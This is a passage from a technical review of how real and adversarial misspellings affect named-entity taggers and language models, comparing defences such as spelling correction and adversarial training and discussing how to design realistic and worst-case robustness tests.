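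| Unrecognised words | Words wrong after correction | Sensitivity | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left as written | 10.2% | 30.3% | 68.0% |
| Passed to the second recogniser | 6.9% | 14.7% | 73.0% |
| Replaced with "a" | 10.6% | 11.3% | 75.0% |

Replacing words with "a" caused the most mistakes but also gave the best protection, scoring 29 points above the undefended classifier. An ordinary spelling corrector reached 67.0% in the same test. These results come from an adaptive, exhaustive search of single edits, so they are more trustworthy than the main study's figures for its corrector, but they concern a different task.

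Replacing unrecognised words with the neutral word "a" worked best for film reviews, but it would work poorly for finding names. Many surnames are missing from any list of 10,000 words, and a name-finder can't find a surname that the recogniser has replaced. Pruthi and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem when they tested a model that judges whether two sentences mean the same. Even without an attack, the neutral word lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 84.0% because it overwrote correctly spelled names. Low sensitivity is therefore useful for a tagger only if the recogniser also preserves the information that determines the tags.

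A tagger also depends on the boundaries between words, which a corrector can get wrong. *Automatic Correction of Writing Anomalies in Hausa Texts* (2025) tested a correction model on text in Hausa, a West African language, using GPT-5.4 to find names. F1 was 0.64 on the original text, 0.19 on the noisy text and 0.37 after correction. Correction recovered only 40% of the loss because it didn't fully restore the word boundaries. The main study's test left every boundary in place, so its corrector didn't have to restore any.

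## Whether the results hold for real misspellings and current models

The main study's misspellings described so far were all generated by a program. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues also tested the taggers on misspellings made by people, which hurt performance far less.

The German corpus marks its misspelled words. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues kept all 4,319 sentences that contain one out of the training and test texts. About 4% of the words in these sentences are misspelled (4,706 of 115,801), whereas the attack misspelled about 56% of the words in its German test text. The team also collected 41 Thai tweets, each with at least one spelling error. For these tests, they trained the defended taggers on every edit type, including insertions. The table shows F1 scores.

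| Tagger | German, as written | German, corrected | Thai tweets, as written | Thai tweets, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.18 | 97.76 | 68.84 | 68.84 |
| Adversarial training | 98.17 | 97.85 | 69.33 | 69.12 |
| With pair loss added | 98.21 | 97.69 | 68.81 | 68.74 |
| With triplet loss added | 98.15 | 97.68 | 69.08 | 69.15 |

No defence clearly helped on the text as people wrote it. The largest gain, 0.49 points on the tweets, was not statistically significant, and the spelling corrector lowered every German score.

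### Why the German score stayed high

The undefended tagger scored 99.07 on clean German text, 75.85 on random misspellings and 98.18 on real ones. The two misspelled texts differ in the number and kind of errors and in the sentences around them.

The number of errors explains most of the gap. Random insertions in 56% of the words lowered the tagger's score by 23.2 points. If the harm is proportional to the share of misspelled words, the same insertions in 4% of the words would lower the score by about 1.7 points, to 97.4. The real errors lowered it by 0.9 points.

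Real errors seem to do about half as much harm per misspelled word as random insertions, adding roughly 22 wrong tags per 100 compared with 41. Even this difference may come partly from the number of errors. In the random text, a misspelled word usually has misspelled neighbours, so the context gives the tagger little help, while a real error mostly stands among correctly spelled words.

The kind of error may also matter. People confuse words that sound alike, such as the German "das" ("the" or "that") and the conjunction "dass", while inserting a random character rarely produces another word.

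The sentences with real errors average 27 words, compared with 19 for those in the ordinary test text. They may be harder to tag even when every word is spelled correctly, in which case the misspellings lower the score by less than 0.9 points.

Adversarial training recovered 70% of the F1 that random insertions had removed from the German tagger. Recovering the same share of the 0.9 points would have raised the score by about 0.6 points, or 720 words, but the score didn't rise at all. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues explain this by the high starting score, which left little room for improvement. But the scores have standard deviations of only 0.01 and 0.02, so a gain of 0.6 points would have been easy to see. More likely, real errors differ from the edits used in training, or most of the 0.9 points come from harder sentences rather than misspellings.

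A tester could separate these causes by scoring several copies of the same sentences:

| Copy of the sentences | What the change from the row above measures |
|---|---|
| All words spelled correctly | Starting point |
| The writers' own misspellings | Harm from real errors |
| A random misspelling in each of the same words | Effect of the kind of error |
| A chosen misspelling in each of the same words | Effect of choosing |
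| A chosen misspelling in every eligible word | Effect of the number of errors |

To make the first copy, somebody has to correct the misspelled words by hand, which means 4,706 corrections for the German sentences. The candidate rules would also have to allow short words, since people misspell those too.

### What 41 tweets can show

The Thai score of 68.84 is about 25 points below the tagger's score on clean Thai text, but misspellings probably cause only part of that drop. The tagger and its ELMo vectors were trained on technical papers, which differ from tweets in vocabulary and style. If each tweet had one misspelled word, those words would make up 4% of the text, and tagging them wrongly could account for only about 4 of the 31 points between the tagger's score and 100. The tweets may well contain more misspellings. Tagging a corrected copy of the tweets would show how much of the drop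 the misspellings cause.

The two scores also don't measure quite the same task, because Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues converted the tagger's 47 Thai tags to a simpler set for the tweets.

The tweets contain only 965 words, so the gain of 0.49 points from adversarial training amounts to about five words. If two taggers disagreed on a tenth of the words, chance alone could easily produce a difference of a point or two, so the test can't rule out a modest benefit. The German result is better evidence that the benefit doesn't carry over, because it uses 120 times as many words.

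### Why the corrector stopped helping

The spelling corrector recovered most of the F1 that the undefended German tagger lost on random misspellings. On real misspellings, it lowered F1 by 0.42 points, adding about 490 wrong tags.

When 4% of the words are misspelled, a corrector has few misspellings to fix and about 111,000 correctly spelled words that it could change by mistake. If it repaired half of the roughly 1,000 extra errors in the German sentences, it must also have caused about 1,000 new ones. That would require a mistake on less than 1% of the correctly spelled words.

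The same reasoning gives a break-even point. If *m* is the share of misspelled words, *g* is the number of tagging errors that correction prevents per misspelled word, and *l* is the number it causes per correctly spelled word, correction helps only when

$$m\,g>(1-m)\,l$$

With *g* = 0.2 and *l* = 0.01, *m* has to exceed 4.8%. It is far higher than that in the attacked text and slightly lower in the German sentences with real errors. Those sentences were selected because they contain errors, so *m* is even lower in ordinary text from the same source, and the corrector would probably do more harm there.

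Adversarial training helped a little after correction. The trained tagger scored 97.85 and the undefended one 97.76, a difference of about 100 words that was significant in all nine comparisons between training runs. Perhaps the training made the tagger better at tagging words that the corrector had changed wrongly.

### Collecting and imitating real errors

Few corpora mark their misspelled words, so researchers collect errors elsewhere and insert them into clean text. One source is Wikipedia's edit history. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi, 2025) compared successive versions of articles and looked for a removed word and an added word that were one edit apart. From 320,000 pages it collected 9,370 pairs in English, 15,000 in German and smaller or similar numbers in four other languages.

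The WikiTypo list contains few misspelled names, which limits its use for testing models that find names. Some of its pairs also aren't typing errors, because editors sometimes replace one correct word with another.

The alternative is to imitate the way people type. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a generator called MulTypo for 12 languages. It works as follows:

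1. Pick a word, with a probability proportional to the square root of its length. A nine-letter word is therefore one and a half times as likely to get an error as a four-letter word.
2. Pick a position in the word, favouring later letters.
3. Replace, insert, delete or swap a letter. A replacement must be a neighbouring key, and a swap must involve letters typed with different hands.
4. Halve the word's chance of getting another error, and repeat until the text has the required number.

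MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged, whether in digits or words, because changing them could change the answer to a question. Zhao and colleagues asked people to judge whether sentences with errors looked natural. Fifteen had errors from MulTypo, and 15 had the same kinds of edit made without regard to keyboard layout. In English, the judges rated an average of 10.0 of the MulTypo sentences as natural, compared with 4.8 of the others. The difference was significant in every language except Arabic.

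Typing errors like those MulTypo generates often fall outside the main study's rules, which don't allow adding a letter after the last one or replacing the last letter. For example, MulTypo can turn "green" into "greenm" or "ideas" into "ideaa".

Zhao and colleagues also compared kinds of error while keeping the number of errors the same, which was not possible in the German test. They used the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open language model from Google. The table shows its scores with 40% of the words misspelled.

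| Task | Random edits | Errors from Wikipedia | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 48.83 | 50.20 | 49.30 |
| Reading comprehension | 63.20 | 63.62 | 64.90 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 33.20 | 33.90 | 37.52 |
| School mathematics | 26.00 | 36.20 | 42.70 |
| Translation | 30.16 | 28.12 | 31.39 |

The kind of error mattered a great deal in mathematics but little in most other tasks. MulTypo's rule about numbers may explain some of the gap in mathematics, since an error in "fifteen" can make a problem unsolvable for anyone.

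Across five tasks and three error rates, MulTypo's errors were the mildest in 12 of 15 comparisons. The Wikipedia errors were milder than random edits in only eight of the 15. Real errors are therefore not always milder than random ones, and the mild result in German may depend on the text or the task. None of the five tasks involves tagging words, so the comparison would have to be repeated on a tagger.

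### Newer name-finders

Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues tested nine multilingual models, with 0.2 billion to 13 billion parameters, on three tasks. One task was to find names in Wikipedia text in English, German, Spanish, French and Turkish. For this task they simulated keyboard slips, because WikiTypo, the collection of Wikipedia errors they used for the other two tasks, has few misspelled names. They fine-tuned each model on clean text and then misspelled 8% to 11% of the words in the test text. The table shows average F1 for six of the models.

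| Model | Parameters | Clean | Misspelled | Points lost | Share of clean F1 lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 0.2 billion | 90.17 | 86.29 | 3.9 | 4.3% |
| XLM-R | 0.3 billion | 88.23 | 84.80 | 3.4 | 3.9% |
| mT5, smallest | 0.3 billion | 38.10 | 36.09 | 2.0 | 5.3% |
| mT5, largest | 13 billion | 45.20 | 43.26 | 1.9 | 4.3% |
| Falcon | 7 billion | 50.67 | 45.98 | 4.7 | 9.3% |
| BLOOM | 7 billion | 58.11 | 49.79 | 8.3 | 14.3% |

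The mT5 models lost the fewest points, so Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues conclude that they are the most robust, but their scores on clean text were low to begin with. The largest mT5 lost as large a share of its clean score as mBERT, a much smaller model from 2018. mBERT also scored twice as high on misspelled text, which makes it the better choice for finding names there.

The low scores may reflect the training more than the models. All nine used the same settings for this task, and the largest mT5 did worse on clean text than a version with about a tenth of its parameters, so the table is poor evidence about whether size helps a tagger. The large losses of Falcon and BLOOM are harder to dismiss. Their averages cover fewer languages, but BLOOM also lost more than mBERT in each of the three languages it was tested on. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues suggest that models trained only to predict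 the next word are less suited to finding names.

They also fine-tuned BLOOM on misspelled text alone. In English this narrowed the gap between its clean and misspelled scores from 6.1 points to 3.4, mostly because the clean score fell by 2.2 points. The misspelled score rose by only 0.5. The main study avoided such a loss by training on both the clean and misspelled versions of each sentence.

A misspelled name is often unfamiliar to a model, and unfamiliar names can cause errors even when spelled correctly. Walkowiak (2025), in *Resilience of Named Entity Recognition models against adversarial attacks*, tested two Polish named entity recognition models without misspelling anything. One attack replaced a name with another of the same type from elsewhere in the data, and the other replaced a word near a name. The attacker could see only the models' tags.

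| Model | Data | F1 before | F1 with names replaced | F1 with nearby words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liner2 (CRF with hand-made features) | Mixed texts | 86 | 76 | 84 |
| WiNER (transformer) | Mixed texts | 89 | 71 | 85 |
| Liner2 | Economic texts | 88 | 76 | 86 |
| WiNER | Economic texts | 92 | 75 | 91 |

Replacing names lowered the models' scores by 10 to 18 points. Unfamiliarity accounts for only part of this drop, because Polish names change their endings with their role in the sentence, and a name taken from another sentence may have the wrong ending. A misspelling test could still use name replacement as a control. If replacing "Baghdad" with the correctly spelled name of a rarely mentioned city lowers the score as much as replacing it with "Bagkdad", the tagger is weak on unfamiliar names in general, and training on misspellings may not be the best remedy.

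The transformer scored higher than the other model on clean text, but its score fell more under the name attack, mostly because it found only part of some names. In the mixed texts, the share of names it found only in part rose from 8% to 22%, and the share it missed completely rose from 5% to 9%. Walkowiak scored tags on all words, including those outside names, so these F1 scores aren't comparable with scores based on exact matches of whole names.

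### A name-finder inside a phishing detector

Misspelling names hardly affected the BERT model that *PiMRef* uses to mark the organisation an email's sender claims to represent. The model's training data included names with altered letters. *PiMRef* tested the model by applying DeepWordBug's edits to the names in 385 emails. Depending on the edit type, the model recognised 90% to 94% of the names before the edits and 91% to 94% afterwards.

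Recognition rose by a percentage point for two of the four edit types. This is a sign of a weak attack, so the result is closer to a score on random misspellings than to a worst case. The task is also fairly easy, because an email tends to give the sender's organisation in predictable places, such as the sender's name or the closing line, and the edits left the surrounding words intact. Without the score of a model trained only on clean names, it is unclear how much training on altered names helped.

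Misspellings caused much more trouble in the system's next step, where *PiMRef* compares each name with a list of known organisations to find which email domains the organisation uses. The table shows how often a misspelled name still matched the right organisation, using word vectors from BERT or from CharacterBERT, a version of BERT that reads letters.

| Edit | BERT | CharacterBERT |
|---|---|---|
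| Delete a letter | 22% | 73% |
| Replace a letter | 22% | 75% |
| Swap letters | 15% | 85% |
| Repeat a letter | 20% | 92% |

If the two steps fail independently, the system recognises and matches about 67% of names with a deleted letter when it uses CharacterBERT, and about 20% when it uses BERT. Testing the name-finder alone would not reveal this weakness. Removing names from medical records requires no matching, so the name-finder's own score matters most for that task.

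### Large language models

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open language models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families on the five tasks in the earlier table. With 10% of the words misspelled, the largest Gemma model lost 3.7% of its average score and the smallest lost 9.9%. Larger models weren't always more robust, since the mid-sized Qwen model lost more than the smallest. Training the models to follow instructions raised their scores but didn't make them more robust, and neither did adding more worked examples to the prompt.

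The results also varied by language. With 10% of the words misspelled, Gemma's average score in English rose slightly, while its score in Russian fell by 11.9%. But in the name-finding test by Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues, mBERT lost more points in English than in any of the other four languages. The differences the main study found between English, Thai and German may therefore not carry over to other models.

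All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier and are small by current standards, with at most 13 billion parameters, so their scores probably understate how well the best models now handle misspelled text. More importantly for taggers, the tasks let a model use the rest of the passage to work around a misspelled word, whereas a name-finder has to label the word itself.

Fine-tuned language models can also find names. Zhan and colleagues tested eight open models and concluded that this ability doesn't come merely from memorising names together with their types. If so, a misspelled name may be less of a problem for these models than for one that relied on memory, but only a test on misspelled text could confirm that.

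None of these newer studies of misspelled or altered text uses a full-access attack. Zhao and colleagues and Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues insert errors without using the model, and the other two attacks use at most the model's outputs. Their scores are therefore best compared with the main study's column for random misspellings. They don't show how far a gradient-based search would lower the scores of newer models.

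A search for misspellings that raise the loss is possible with any open model, but the loss needs to be modified if the model labels names by rewriting the sentence with brackets around them. The correct output then includes the misspelling itself, so "Bagkdad" can raise the loss simply because it is hard to copy, even if the model still recognises it as a place. The attacker can avoid this by computing the loss only on the brackets and the type of each name, or by counting the names the model labels incorrectly.

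### Realistic or worst-case tests

The choice of test depends mainly on whether the errors are accidental or deliberate. If they are accidental, as in doctors' notes, a realistic test shows how well the tagger will work in practice. The test should use text from the place where the tagger will be used, with errors at the rate found there.

A realistic test should also report the error rate on misspelled words separately, because overall F1 doesn't show it. The German score of 98.18 corresponds to about 2,100 wrong tags. If all of them were on misspelled words, the tagger would have mistagged 45% of those words.

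The separate rate also shows how much misspellings matter compared with other mistakes. Suppose a hospital's notes contain 100,000 names, 2% of them misspelled, and the tagger misses 5% of the correctly spelled names and 30% of the misspelled ones. It misses 4,900 correctly spelled names and 600 misspelled ones, so even a perfect defence against misspellings would leave most of the missed names in the notes.

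A worst-case test is necessary when someone gains from a particular mistake by the model and can choose the spelling, as the sender of a phishing email can. An average over typical errors is a poor guide to how the model will handle the one misspelling that person picks. The test should allow only a few edits if the text has to look normal to its readers.

Anyone evaluating a defence should test it on both adversarial and real misspellings, because the two tests gave opposite results for the main study's defences. The corrector raised the German tagger's score by 23 points under attack but lowered it by 0.4 points on real errors, so a developer who ran only the attack would have installed it and made the tagger worse on ordinary text. Adversarial training added 17 points under attack, but a developer who ran only the realistic test would have rejected it.

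A model with a good worst-case score may also still do poorly on real errors, since the candidate rules exclude many mistakes that people make. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues suggest adding constraints to make the attack's misspellings more natural. A tester could do this by taking each word's candidates from a list such as WikiTypo, using a keyboard model for names, and limiting the share of misspelled words to the rate in real text. The attack would then search for the most harmful errors among those that people plausibly make.
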